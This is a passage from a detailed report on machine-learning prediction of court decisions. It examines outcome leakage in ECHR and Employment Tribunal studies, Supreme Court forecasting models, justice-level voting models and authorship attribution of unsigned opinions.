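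Agrawal and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on the appeals courts using about 15,000 trial court opinions, more than three times as much data as they had for the Supreme Court. The appeals courts affirm 78% of the time, and the best model was right in 79% of cases, only one percentage point better than always predicting that the court would affirm.

Researchers can use the *Super-SCOTUS* dataset to compare earlier and later documents from the same cases. Fang and colleagues linked 6,733 cases argued between 1955 and 2019 to their argument transcripts, opinions, database codes and various summaries. They left out briefs and other documents from before the argument, saying that most are not public. That claim is doubtful for recent terms, since Medvedeva and McBride note that the Court publishes most of its case filings, including the parties' briefs.

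They kept 5,205 cases and trained models to label each decision liberal or conservative. The labels were split almost evenly (49.7% to 50.3%), so the data needed no rebalancing. They trained on 4,133 cases up to 2002, used 536 from 2003 to 2010 to choose between versions of each model, and tested on 536 from 2011 to 2019. One set of models received the argument transcript, which predates the decision. The other received the syllabus, an official summary that the Court's reporter of decisions prepares and that appears with the opinion.

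Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 52.1% of the 536 test cases. The best transcript model, BERT with the opening of the argument, was right in 56.3%, or about 22 more cases. That is a small gain for the best of six attempts, and another attempt scored 47.2%, worse than random guessing. BERT's length limit partly explains the weak result. The average transcript has 10,866 words, so BERT received roughly the first 4%, usually the petitioner's lawyer setting out the case before the justices had asked much.

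BERT reached 66.2% when given the end of the syllabus, where the Court's reporter states whether the judgment below is affirmed or reversed, and 53.7% when given the beginning. If the labels had been "affirm" and "reverse", the model would only have had to identify the outcome stated in the text. The labels were instead "liberal" and "conservative", which makes the task harder because a reversal can be either, depending on what the lower court decided.

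The always-reverse rule, which predicts the opposite of the lower court's direction, is right in nearly every case the petitioner wins. Petitioners won 64% of the cases in the training years. If the rate was similar in the test years, the rule would have beaten the best transcript model by almost eight points and come within about two points of the model whose input included the result.

| Study | Text given to the model | Cases | Guessing the commoner outcome | Best accuracy | Task |
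|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsayed and colleagues | Oyez fact summaries | 2,384 (6,928 rows with copies) | 89% (50% with copies) | 68% | Mostly categorisation |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Appeals court opinions | about 4,300 | 65% | 63.5% | Forecasting |
| Agrawal and colleagues | The same, plus judges' biographies and case features | about 4,300 | 65% | 68.1% | Forecasting, except for features coded later |
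| Fang and colleagues | Opening of the argument transcript | 5,205 | 52.1% | 56.3% | Forecasting |
| Fang and colleagues | End of the syllabus | 5,205 | 52.1% | 66.2% | Inference from a stated outcome |

The accuracies in different rows are not comparable because the labels and test cases differ. Each model's gain over its baseline is more informative. No model that had only text from before the ruling beat its baseline by more than about four percentage points.

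### The case against, and what opinion classifiers are for

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, argue that lawyers should trust AI most where its work is easiest to check. Checking is easy when the task has a clear right answer and the model has access to the information that determines it. Sorting requests for legal help by area of law meets both conditions, but predicting court decisions fails the second because the outcome depends on things that aren't in any document the model receives.

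Relying on Medvedeva and McBride's survey, they then describe most published outcome prediction as leakage, in which the model "essentially has access to the answers". This is literally true of identification, where the text states the verdict. Most papers in the survey, however, use only the fact sections of judgments, where the answer leaks through the selection of facts, as in the trailer example. A researcher who reads only the quoted description may think that deleting the verdict solves the problem.

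Kapoor and colleagues also argue that even genuine forecasts face several problems. The documents leave out some of the context, rulings depend on how particular judges read the arguments, and there is never much relevant data for any one court because the judges, statutes and precedents all change. Some of these problems are smaller at the Supreme Court, which has nine well-known judges and makes most filings public. Stiglitz's model, trained on fifteen years of the Court's documents, later picked the right outcome in 82% of the cases of OT2024, so low accuracy is not inevitable. But the shortage of data remains, and general-purpose language models may also have memorised rulings.

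They suggest that a well-tested model could help lawyers find the features of a brief that tend to go with losing, much as the Social Security Administration already uses software to flag draft decisions that fail to address a medical claim. A lawyer can check such a warning against the document and ignore it if it is wrong. But they oppose using outcome predictions to make decisions or final recommendations.

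Classifiers trained on opinions can be defended because many useful questions concern cases the Court has already decided. Medvedeva and colleagues criticise the misuse of the word "prediction", but say that classifying final judgments can help to identify the factors and arguments that matter to a court. The opinion's author knew the result, but that is not a defect for a researcher who wants to know how the Court justifies its decisions.

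*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a set of seven tests of legal language understanding, includes one in which a model must assign a Supreme Court opinion to one of 14 issue areas, such as criminal procedure or civil rights. The labels come from the Supreme Court Database. The training set has 5,000 opinions from 1946 to 1982. Another 1,400 opinions are used for development, and 1,400 from 1991 to 2016 are used for the final test. The simplest model compared is a support vector machine with TF-IDF weights for phrases of up to three words. The others include versions of BERT trained on legal text and models that accept about eight times as much text as BERT.

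This task meets both conditions that Kapoor and colleagues set. The opinion contains everything the model needs, and a lawyer who disagrees with a label can check it against the opinion and correct it. A working topic classifier could sort decided cases for a lawyer looking for precedents, or assign provisional topic codes to a new term's cases while the database's human coders spend months on the definitive ones. It does not need to beat the always-reverse rule, because it does not predict who will win.

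Political direction is harder to automate. The syllabus model of Fang and colleagues got a third of the test cases wrong, far too many for a database that other researchers will rely on. Its F1 score (the plain average for the two directions) was 78.5 out of 100 where the majority had only 50% to 60% of the votes, but 52.5 where at least 90% of the justices agreed. Fang and colleagues suggest that unanimous cases often have little political content. If so, "liberal" and "conservative" may be poor labels for those cases whoever applies them, and a better algorithm will not help much.

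Even finding a stated outcome takes some care. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of UK employment tribunals, instructs annotators to record the substance of each result rather than the judge's wording, because "dismissed" can follow a full hearing in which the claim failed on its merits. Annotators must also record whether the text makes the outcome of each claim clear. Similarly, "vacated" in a Supreme Court opinion does not make clear who has really won.

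Opinions can also help to train a forecasting model. Medvedeva and McBride accept final judgments as training material, provided that every test uses only what was available before the decision. Problems arise when a forecasting model takes the output of an opinion classifier as an input. For example, a team might fill in the "issue area" column for past cases by running a topic classifier on the opinions, which were not available before the decisions. A pending case has no opinion, so somebody has to fill in that column from the briefs, and the model then receives a different kind of information from the kind it was trained on.

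## Accuracy with and without text written after the decision

The invented trailer search example showed how an opinion can hint at its result without stating it. To measure how much these hints add to a model's score, researchers need thousands of decided cases and, ideally, documents written before and after each decision. The US Supreme Court decides too few cases for a good test, so the best evidence comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers.

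### Strasbourg's 79%

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained support vector machines on 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. They chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would have been right half the time. Their best model was right in 79% of cases.

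Aletras and colleagues took their text from the published judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, leaving out the part that announces the outcome. The most useful section for prediction was "the circumstances of the case", where the Court sets out the facts of the applicant's case. They acknowledged that the Court might have shaped this account "to fit a specific preferred outcome", but used it because they had no access to the applications and briefs. They argued that the bias was small because the Court takes most of its facts from national courts and has to look impartial, and because the parties usually accept its account and argue only about the law.

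The data had other problems. Medvedeva and colleagues report that some of the Court's own arguments, with references to the outcome, had stayed in the text, and that a later study without this error averaged 75% accuracy across nine articles of the Convention. The 2016 paper also reports that 360 of the 584 cases had no section on the law, because the Court had rejected them as inadmissible and the dataset counted them as non-violations. This cannot explain all 360, because the dataset had only 292 non-violations. At least 68 cases in which the Court found a violation must have lacked that section too. The program that cut the judgments into sections may have lost some text or put it in the wrong place.

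### The same cases before and after judgment

Medvedeva and colleagues used documents that the European Court of Human Rights publishes before it decides a case to test whether the Court's account of the facts reveals the result. For 15% to 20% of applications, the Court sends the accused government a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions, often years before the judgment.

The team matched these documents to the final judgments by application number. It trained each model twice, once on the facts in the judgments and once on the earlier documents, and tested both versions on the same cases from a later year. For the 2019 test, for example, it trained the models on cases from 2000 to 2018. The models were a support vector machine that used phrases of up to five words; LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text; and H-BERT, which processes the first eight paragraphs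 separately and combines them.

| Plain-average F1, by test year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, facts from the judgment | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine, earlier document | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| H-BERT, facts from the judgment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| H-BERT, earlier document | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
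| LEGAL-BERT, facts from the judgment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| LEGAL-BERT, earlier document | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model did worse on the earlier documents than on the facts in the judgments. In 2019, H-BERT was right 92% of the time with the judgment's facts and 65% with the earlier document. The Court found a violation in 311 of that year's 540 test cases, so always predicting "violation" would have been right 58% of the time. H-BERT's advantage over this baseline fell from 34 percentage points to 7.

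The difference in length does not explain the drop. The judgment facts averaged about 2,000 words and the earlier documents about 1,800. When the team cut text from the middle of the judgment facts to match the shorter length, the support vector machine's scores barely changed for 2018 and 2020 and rose from 0.79 to 0.83 for 2019.

Missing information probably explains some of the drop in accuracy. The earlier document gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also covers the government's reply. A model trained on the earlier document therefore loses both the judgment's hints about the outcome and the government's side of the argument, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. JURI SAYS, a live forecaster of Strasbourg decisions from Medvedeva's group, is right about 70% of the time. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, raises the same problem about it,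 because the judges will have considered sources that the model never receives.

However, the scores of the more sophisticated models suggest that much of the drop in accuracy came from losing hints about the outcome. On judgment text, which was written by people who already knew the result, the two BERT models beat the support vector machine by 5 to 13 points from 2016 to 2019, but on the earlier documents H-BERT was about level with it and LEGAL-BERT was worse.

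Scores on judgment facts fell sharply in 2020. H-BERT's accuracy dropped from 92% in 2019 to 56%, and the models missed more than half of the violations. Every model, with either kind of text, was less accurate than always predicting "violation", which would have been right 67% of the time. The team checked the length of the texts, the vocabulary, the mix of countries and the Court's policies, found nothing unusual, and called the year an anomaly.

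Medvedeva and colleagues summarise a study that shows a similar pattern in disciplinary proceedings against American lawyers. Models predicting whether a bar association would investigate a complaint reached a weighted F1 of at most 0.52 from the complaint alone. The score rose to 0.70 when the models also received the codes that intake staff had assigned after reading the complaint.

Text written after the decision does not guarantee a high score, though. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the Strasbourg court's own account of the facts in 22 recent freedom of expression cases, along with a list of the precedents the court had cited. The model was right in 17 or 18 cases, depending on the prompt, while always answering "violation" would have been right in 17. Twenty-two cases are too few to show much, and about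 half the judgments could have been in the model's training data. Unlike H-BERT, however, GPT-5.4 had not been trained on thousands of labelled Strasbourg judgments, so it had less opportunity to learn which phrases go with which result.

Even the Court's account can leave out what decides a point. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, the Court accepted that a restriction on photocopies and printouts sent to a prisoner was lawful because the parties did not dispute its lawfulness. The model did not have the submissions containing that concession, and one of its answers leaned towards finding the restriction unlawful.

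### Removing the giveaways at the Employment Tribunal

Researchers studying the Employment Tribunal cannot repeat the Strasbourg comparison, because they can rarely get the claim forms and employers' responses. They can instead take the judgments and remove the phrases that reveal the result. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, published in July 2026, tested how much difference removing those phrases makes.

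The data covered 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. One judgment may settle several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, and the models predicted a win, a loss or some other result for each. They received a description of the claim, averaging about six tokens, and a summary of the facts, about 80. Language models had extracted both from the judgments, with instructions designed to keep outcomes out of the summaries. The language model DeepSeek also labelled the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims. No case had claims in both sets, but the team does not report holding out later years for testing.

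The best model, a linear classifier that used three-word phrases, had a plain-average F1 of 0.623. DeepSeek scored 0.47 when prompted without examples and 0.54 with five. Law PhD students specialising in employment law, working from the same short texts, scored about 0.51. Always predicting a loss would score about 0.22.

The students also marked claims whose text revealed the result. About a quarter of the test claims (289 of 1,128) were marked by at least one student, even though the instructions were to leave outcomes out. Some cues were explicit, such as a statement that a claim "succeeds". Others were implicit, such as a finding that a party "failed to establish" an allegation, which a tribunal can make only after weighing the evidence. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on the marked claims. The exception used single words, so it could not learn phrases like these.

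The team then asked DeepSeek to flag which of the best classifier's 5,000 phrases plausibly revealed the result. It flagged 200, including "claimant failed to", "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend".

| Three-word-phrase classifier | Plain-average F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Trained on all, flagged phrases removed from the test claims | 0.609 |
| Retrained and tested without the flagged phrases | 0.616 |
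| Trained on the 200 flagged phrases alone | 0.561 |

The 200 phrases alone were enough to beat the specialists, yet a classifier without access to them lost less than one point. The team concludes that models use giveaways when they are available but can still learn "genuine legal signals" without them, so researchers can keep using judgments if they check them carefully.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on the list of 200 phrases being nearly complete, which is doubtful. A law professor and a PhD candidate each checked a sample of 30 phrases. They agreed on 73% of them, while DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53%, about what random guessing would give. The list probably includes some phrases that don't reveal the outcome, such as "Unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a claim for unpaid wages and so is known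 from the day the worker files it. Some of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek left alone may well reveal the outcome. The experiment shows that the classifier did not need those 200 phrases, but it does not show whether the classifier relied on law or on other hints instead.

### Why a model recovers after masking

An experiment on Strasbourg cases shows that a retrained model can fall back on incidental features of the text. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* used a dataset of about 11,000 fact sections. Some 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were complaints that the Court had rejected as inadmissible, which the dataset labelled "no violation". Nearly all of their fact sections opened with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Their paragraph numbers were low because, unlike full judgments, these decisions had no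 section on procedure before the facts.

A model could therefore identify many of the non-violations from the numbering. When the team removed the paragraph numbers from the test documents, the model's plain-average F1 fell from 81 to 51 out of 100. When the team retrained the model without paragraph numbers, the score rose to 83.

Models trained without the numbers still relied on the stock sentence. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case in which the Court had found a violation could flip the prediction. Their recovery therefore doesn't show that they had learned some law in place of the lost shortcut, as the Employment Tribunal model had.

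The team also compared the paragraphs that most influenced each model's predictions with those a legal expert had marked as relevant. The overlap was 30% for the original model, compared with 28% for paragraphs picked at random. The team then retrained the model with a penalty for using the length of the text, the accused state or a list of telltale words. The overlap rose only to 34%, and the F1 score stayed at 82. A model can evidently score above 80 while giving little weight to what a lawyer would consider important.

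Length indicates the result because the Court needs fewer facts to reject a complaint on a formal ground than to rule on its merits. Emphasis is harder to remove because it doesn't depend on particular words. When the question is whether a state did enough to protect someone, the Court can emphasize the authorities' failures if it will find a violation, or their efforts to improve the law if it won't. Deleting "violation" and "failed to" would leave either account almost intact.

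*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), an audit of legal tests built from court registries in several European countries, found a similar limit in a simpler task, sorting documents into categories. On one Dutch test, searching for the category names gave the right answer 96.5% of the time, but only 51.2% after the team masked the names. Other clues remained, such as case-number prefixes, so the team treats a score after masking as an upper bound on what a model can do beyond looking up the answer. The tribunal classifier's 0.616 is also best read as an upper bound.

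A cue can be legally irrelevant without being leakage. The team behind the "represented" experiment tried to stop its models from using the identity of the accused state, since no judge should rule against a country for being that country. Medvedeva and colleagues left it in, because some states often violate particular rights and the judges know which state is accused. Leaving it in is right for a forecast, because a lawyer would also know the accused state before the ruling.

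### What applies to the US Supreme Court

The problem applies fully to Supreme Court opinions, which are, if anything, more exposed to hindsight than the Strasbourg text. Court staff at Strasbourg draft the facts while the case is in progress and finalise them only after the decision. A Supreme Court justice normally receives the assignment to write the majority opinion after the justices have voted, and so knows the intended result before starting to write.

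An opinion's length could also reveal the outcome. The Court overturns some judgments summarily in short, unsigned opinions, and a model trained on a mix of these and argued cases would learn to associate short opinions with reversal. The Court also sometimes dismisses a case after agreeing to hear it, which leaves the lower court's judgment in place. Labelling those dismissals "affirm" would repeat the mistake of counting inadmissible complaints as non-violations.

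The size of the effect in employment tribunal cases does not carry over to the Supreme Court. An employment tribunal hears witnesses and decides whom to believe, so a phrase like "claimant failed to" may amount to the result. The Supreme Court mostly takes the facts as the lower courts found them, which leaves fewer such cues. This is only partly reassuring, because Aletras and colleagues made the same argument about Strasbourg, and scores still fell sharply without the Strasbourg court's account.

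The 7-point advantage that remained in Strasbourg in 2019 is no guide to the Supreme Court either. Many complaints in Strasbourg, such as those about prison conditions, repeat earlier ones, so a model can learn which types usually succeed. The Supreme Court chooses its cases, often because lower courts have disagreed about the law, and their outcomes are likely to be harder to predict. Even if the advantage carried over, 7 points would mean about four more correct predictions in a term of 56 cases.

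American researchers have better documents for a before-and-after experiment. They could use the lower court's opinion and both sides' briefs, so they would not have to rely on one party's account. In the closest comparison so far, *Super-SCOTUS* compares argument transcripts with syllabuses. It does not isolate the effect of how the Court tells the facts, because the input to its best syllabus model included the result of the case.

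### Questions for a vendor or a paper

Medvedeva and McBride wrote a checklist for researchers who build these systems. A lawyer deciding whether to rely on one can ask:

1. What text did the model receive? Ask for the complete input for one decided case, including any codes and summaries. "The facts of the case" is not an adequate answer, as the tribunal summaries showed.
2. Who wrote it? A party's lawyer and the judge below wrote without knowing what the Supreme Court would do. The Court's reporter, a website editor or a language model summarising the opinion did not.
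3. On what date did the text reach its present form? For every test case, that date must be earlier than the ruling.
4. Which later period did the test cover, and did training stop before it began? H-BERT passed this test in 2019 and still owed most of its advantage to text from the judgments, so a good answer here does not make up for a bad one to question 3. For a language model, also ask when its own training data ends.
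5. How many cases were in the test, and how often would always predicting "reverse" have been right on those same cases?
6. If the developers removed giveaways from after-the-fact text, what did they remove, and what score did the model get on documents from before the decision? A good score after masking does not answer the second part.
7. What was the score in each year, including the worst?

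## Models that learn the justices rather than the law

A vendor could answer all seven of those questions well and still be selling a model that has learned no law. The same nine justices decide every merits case and their votes are public, so a model can predict outcomes fairly well just by learning how each one tends to vote.

### Nine justices on one line

The usual summary of a justice's voting habits is the Martin–Quinn score, named after Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, two of the scholars behind the 2002 forecasting contest. It gives each justice a position on a left–right scale, using only votes. The calculation assumes that

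P(justice votes to reverse) = Φ(α + β × θ),

where θ is the justice's position, and α and β belong to the case. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. A positive β means that justices further to the right are more likely to reverse, and a negative β means the opposite. Changing α moves all nine towards reversing or affirming. Software searches for the positions and case values that best fit the recorded votes, and lets each justice's position drift from one term to the next.

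For OT2024, Epstein and colleagues report scores from −4.19 for Sonia Sotomayor to 3.11 for Clarence Thomas. The scores of John Roberts (0.33), Amy Coney Barrett (0.53) and Brett Kavanaugh (0.56) are too close together to identify with confidence the median justice, whose vote decides a case that splits the Court along the scale. Barrett has a 35% chance of being the median, Kavanaugh 34% and Roberts 27%.

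A lawyer can't turn these scores into a forecast without knowing more about the case. In an invented case with β = 1 and α = 0, Barrett's chance of voting to reverse is Φ(0.53), or 70%, and all six justices with positive scores are more likely than not to reverse. If α is −1 instead, Barrett's chance falls to 32%. Only Thomas, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch are still more likely than not to reverse, so the Court probably affirms. Only α differs between the two versions, and the calculation derives α from the votes in that case. A forecaster has to estimate α before the vote, from the briefs or something else about the dispute.

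A single scale also misses much of how the justices vote. Gorsuch's score (1.10) lies between Kavanaugh's and Alito's (2.53). If the scale fully explained the votes, Gorsuch would side with both of them whenever they agreed with each other, which they did in 74% of the divided cases of OT2024. He agreed with Kavanaugh in only 45% of them. According to SCOTUSblog's *Statpack OT24 Final June 27* (2025), just 9% of decisions were 6–3 with the three liberal justices dissenting, and another 6% were 6–3 with Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch dissenting. The Court was unanimous in 42% of decisions, which left no differences between the justices' votes for the scale to explain.

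Scores also change over time. Sotomayor's was −1.67 for 2010, according to Oregon State University's *Justices Serving on the Court 2010*. The two figures come from separate calculations, so the comparison is rough, and some of the change may come from the cases the Court heard. A justice whose views stay the same will dissent more often, and appear to move left, if the Court starts taking up bolder conservative claims. Alliances can shift faster. Elena Kagan and Thomas agreed in 13% of divided cases in OT2023 and 42% a term later.

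### Predicting the ninth vote from the other eight

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, tested how well alliances among justices predict a vote. They hid one justice's vote in a case and predicted it from the other eight votes and the Court's record up to that point. Their program had no information about the facts, the legal question or the lower court.

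The program sorts justices into groups and cases into groups, and assumes that the chance of a vote for the petitioner depends only on which two groups are involved. Since the right grouping is unknown, it averages over many and gives more weight to those that better fit the voting record. Suppose Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson have voted for the petitioner, and Thomas and Alito for the respondent. The program groups the case with earlier ones that split the same way, and predicts another justice's vote from how that justice voted in those cases.

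The test covered up to 150 cases from each line-up of justices between 1953 and 2004. The program got 83% of votes right, against 71% for a simple rule that predicts each hidden vote by copying the majority of the other eight justices. In 5–4 cases, the program got 77% and the rule 28%. If the hidden vote belongs to one of the four dissenters, the other eight split 5–3 and the rule always picks the wrong side. If it belongs to one of the five in the majority, the other eight split 4–4 and the rule guesses at random, so it is right half the time. That makes it right on half of five-ninths of these votes, or 28%.

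As a check, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo shuffled the votes among the justices within each case, which kept every tally but removed the stable patterns in who votes with whom. The program's accuracy dropped to 71%, the same as the simple rule's, so its extra 12 points came from those patterns.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's model predicts one justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case, with 83% accuracy. It cannot be used to forecast a vote, because all nine become public at the same moment. They compare the 83% with the 68% that legal experts managed in 2002, although the experts did not have the other eight votes. The prediction is also hard to treat as independent of the case's content, because those eight justices had read the briefs and heard the argument, and their votes carry a good deal of information about the strength of the case.

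The paper interprets stable alliances as a sign of attitudes the justices bring to a case. These could be political, but two justices who share a method of reading statutes would also vote together repeatedly. The alliances also don't explain every vote. Even when given the other eight votes, the program got one vote in six wrong, and more than one in four in cases with at least two dissenters.

### The justices of OT2024, one by one

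Someone forecasting a justice's vote before the decision doesn't know how the other eight will vote. The language model that Stiglitz trained on briefs, lower-court opinions and argument transcripts predicts each justice's vote in each case separately, so its results show which justices' voting habits it learned.

| OT2024 | Martin–Quinn score | Always-reverse rule | Stiglitz's model | Extra votes correct |
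|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | −4.19 | 68% | 86% | 10 |
| Jackson | −2.80 | 71% | 86% | 8 |
| Kagan | −1.85 | 64% | 71% | 4 |
| Roberts | 0.33 | 73% | 77% | 2 |
| Barrett | 0.53 | 66% | 70% | 2 |
| Kavanaugh | 0.56 | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Gorsuch | 1.10 | 55% | 70% | 8 |
| Alito | 2.53 | 56% | 67% | 6 |
| Thomas | 3.11 | 59% | 70% | 6 |

Stiglitz does not publish the always-reverse column. It is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall figures for each justice, so an entry could be off by one vote.

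Stiglitz finds only partial support for political scientists' common expectation that the most ideological justices are the easiest to predict. The model did best on the two most liberal justices but worst on Alito, and did fairly well on Roberts and Kavanaugh. However, Kavanaugh voted to reverse so often that the model's 74% accuracy is no better than the figure in the always-reverse column. The model correctly predicted about half of his votes to affirm, but got about the same number of his votes to reverse wrong. Alito voted to reverse much less often, so the model's 67% is a real gain over always guessing "reverse".

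Measured this way, the model learned most about Gorsuch and the justices near the two ends of the scale, and very little about Roberts, Barrett and Kavanaugh. This is a problem for a lawyer, because each of those three was in the majority in more than 90% of the term's cases. But the forecast for a whole case combines all nine probabilities, and on those forecasts the model beat the rule by 46 cases to 41.

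These numbers are small, as Stiglitz warns. The model's accuracy for Sotomayor differs from its accuracy for Alito with a p-value of 0.02 (a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in fifty) and from its accuracy for Kagan with a p-value of 0.07. Nine justices make 36 pairs, so a couple of pairs would probably pass the usual 0.05 threshold even if the model predicted every justice equally well.

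Stiglitz suggests that the liberal justices are predictable because they are a minority. The conservative majority has more say over which cases the Court takes, and many of the hard ones divide the conservatives. In *NRC v. Texas*, a case about a nuclear regulator's decision, Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that the challengers had no right to sue under the relevant statute. Alito and Thomas dissented and would have ruled on the merits. A left–right scale does little to predict a split like that.

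The model's most instructive error was in *Thompson v. United States*, where it predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to affirm a conviction for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator. The Court ruled unanimously for the defendant, because the statute covers false statements but not merely misleading ones. According to Stiglitz, the model had picked up the two justices' general scepticism towards criminal defendants and given too little weight to their textualism, the view that judges should follow the words of a statute.

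This is plausible, but the term's other notable miss went the opposite way. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. Thomas wrote the majority opinion and Alito joined it, but the model had predicted that both would vote to reverse, and so against the law. (Stiglitz describes a vote to reverse as upholding the law, which must be a slip, since the lower court had already ruled for Texas.) Stiglitz suggests that the model gave too much weight to the justices' habit of using the First Amendment against regulation.

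So one miss supposedly shows too much ideology and the other too much doctrine. Both explanations may be right, but almost any error would fit one of them. A better test would change one detail of a case at a time, such as making the criminal defendant a company, and check whether the prediction for Thomas changes. Stiglitz reports no such test.

### One model for each judge

Another way to learn habits is to train a separate model on each justice. Hamilton (2023), in *Blind Judgement*, trained nine copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each on the opinions of one of the nine justices who sat between 2010 and 2016. Given the issue and a short description of the case, each copy wrote an opinion and a vote, and the system counted the votes.

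The system was right in 60% of 96 test cases, compared with 54% for a single model trained on the Court's majority opinions, a difference of about six cases. The case descriptions came from the syllabus, which is written after the decision, so this was not a forecast. Hamilton gives no comparison with the always-reverse rule.

The simulated justices routinely cited precedents that did not exist. A model can get 60% from the topic of a case, whatever the real reasons for the decision, so better-than-random accuracy doesn't support Hamilton's suggestion that real decisions may not always rest on coherent legal reasoning. The ranking of justices by predictability also evidently depends on the model at least as much as on the justice, which weakens Hamilton's conclusion that conservative justices are more predictable. Alito was the easiest justice for Hamilton's system to predict, at 65% accuracy,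 and the hardest for Stiglitz's, at 67%.

This approach is more likely to work where one judge decides the same question hundreds of times. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 rulings by French courts of appeal on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. French law lists factors for the judge to consider but does not rank them, so a judge's personal habits can affect the result. Zambrano used a language model to extract the features of each dispute from the judgments, and standard classifiers to predict the result. He trained a separate model for each of the 13 presiding judges with the most rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by the other judges.

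The best single-judge model reached an F1 score of 92.85%, while the general model scored 82.63% with many times more training data. The single-judge models did poorly on other judges' rulings. Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity measurably affects the outcome.

The result is probably right in direction, but 92.85% is the best score among 13 models, some of them tested on only about 60 rulings. Rulings are counted per child, not per family, so if siblings were split between the training and test data, the models had been trained on some of the answers. The features come from the judgments, so the models categorise decided cases rather than forecast outcomes. A judge who sits in Nancy hears families from around Nancy, so part of each judge's "signature" may come from the area rather than the judge.

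Zambrano had to replace the judges' names with seven-letter French words such as "Anatole" and "Babiche". Since March 23, 2019, French law has prohibited the reuse of judges' and court clerks' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Violators face up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. A similar American law would cover Martin–Quinn scores and every justice-level result in the table above. Such a ban makes it harder to target or shame individual judges, but if custody depends partly on the judge, as Zambrano's findings indicate, it also withholds information that parents have good reason to want.

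### Recognising a justice without the name

A language model can often tell which justice wrote an opinion even when the name is removed. Ronen Avraham, a law professor at the University of Texas, and colleagues trained one to do this using 4,069 Supreme Court opinions by 17 justices from 1994 to 2024, plus lower-court opinions by the four newest justices. It was right 91% of the time on opinions with known authors, according to Texas Law's *AI Unmasks Unsigned Supreme Court Opinions*.

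The team then tried the model on unsigned opinions. For *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, it attributes the factual part to William Rehnquist with 100% probability and the legal analysis to Anthony Kennedy with 70%. It gives a 90% chance that Alito wrote *Trump v. Anderson*, which kept Donald Trump on Colorado's ballot in 2024. Nobody can check these attributions until the justices' papers open. The 91% may not apply to these opinions, because the author of an unsigned opinion may avoid a personal style and colleagues may rewrite parts of it.

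Texas Law reports Avraham's view that knowing more about individual justices can help lawyers structure their arguments. That seems fair for what lawyers learn from the reasoning in an opinion, but less so for what they learn from its style. Attributing an opinion to a justice happens after the decision, so it does not predict votes, but it shows how much a language model can infer about a justice from text that does not name its author.

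In an October 2026 experiment, reported in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues tried to separate a justice's legal philosophy from the justice's identity. With a law professor's help, they defined 14 dimensions of legal philosophy, such as whether a judge follows a statute's text or its purpose, and whether the judge treats the Constitution's meaning as fixed or evolving. Language models read a justice's earlier opinions, scored each one on every dimension, and averaged the scores into a profile. The models then received the profile without the justice's name, along with a summary of a case and its central legal question, and had to predict the justice's answer.

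The test used 110 cases that divided the Court. Each case appears twice, once for a justice in the majority and once for a dissenter, so the correct answers are opposite. Without a profile, a model receives identical input both times, so its accuracy is 50% by design. Profiles raised the average accuracy of ten models to 61.7%, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%.

All the cases were already decided, and the models seem to have remembered many of them. Without a profile, they gave the Court's own answer 91% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common answer. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to recall. The profiles therefore worked mainly by making the models less likely to repeat an outcome they had memorised. With profiles, accuracy on dissenters rose from 9% to 41%, while accuracy on justices in the majority fell from 91% to 83%.

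Leaving out the dimension closest to party politics barely reduced the gain, which suggests that legal method carries some information of its own. But several of the remaining dimensions, such as formal versus substantive equality, also divide liberals from conservatives, which weakens this evidence. A model might also identify which of eleven justices a profile describes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned the justices' tendencies in training and suggest testing unfamiliar cases. Pending cases would be the obvious choice, since their outcomes cannot be in the training data.

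### What a justice's habits are worth

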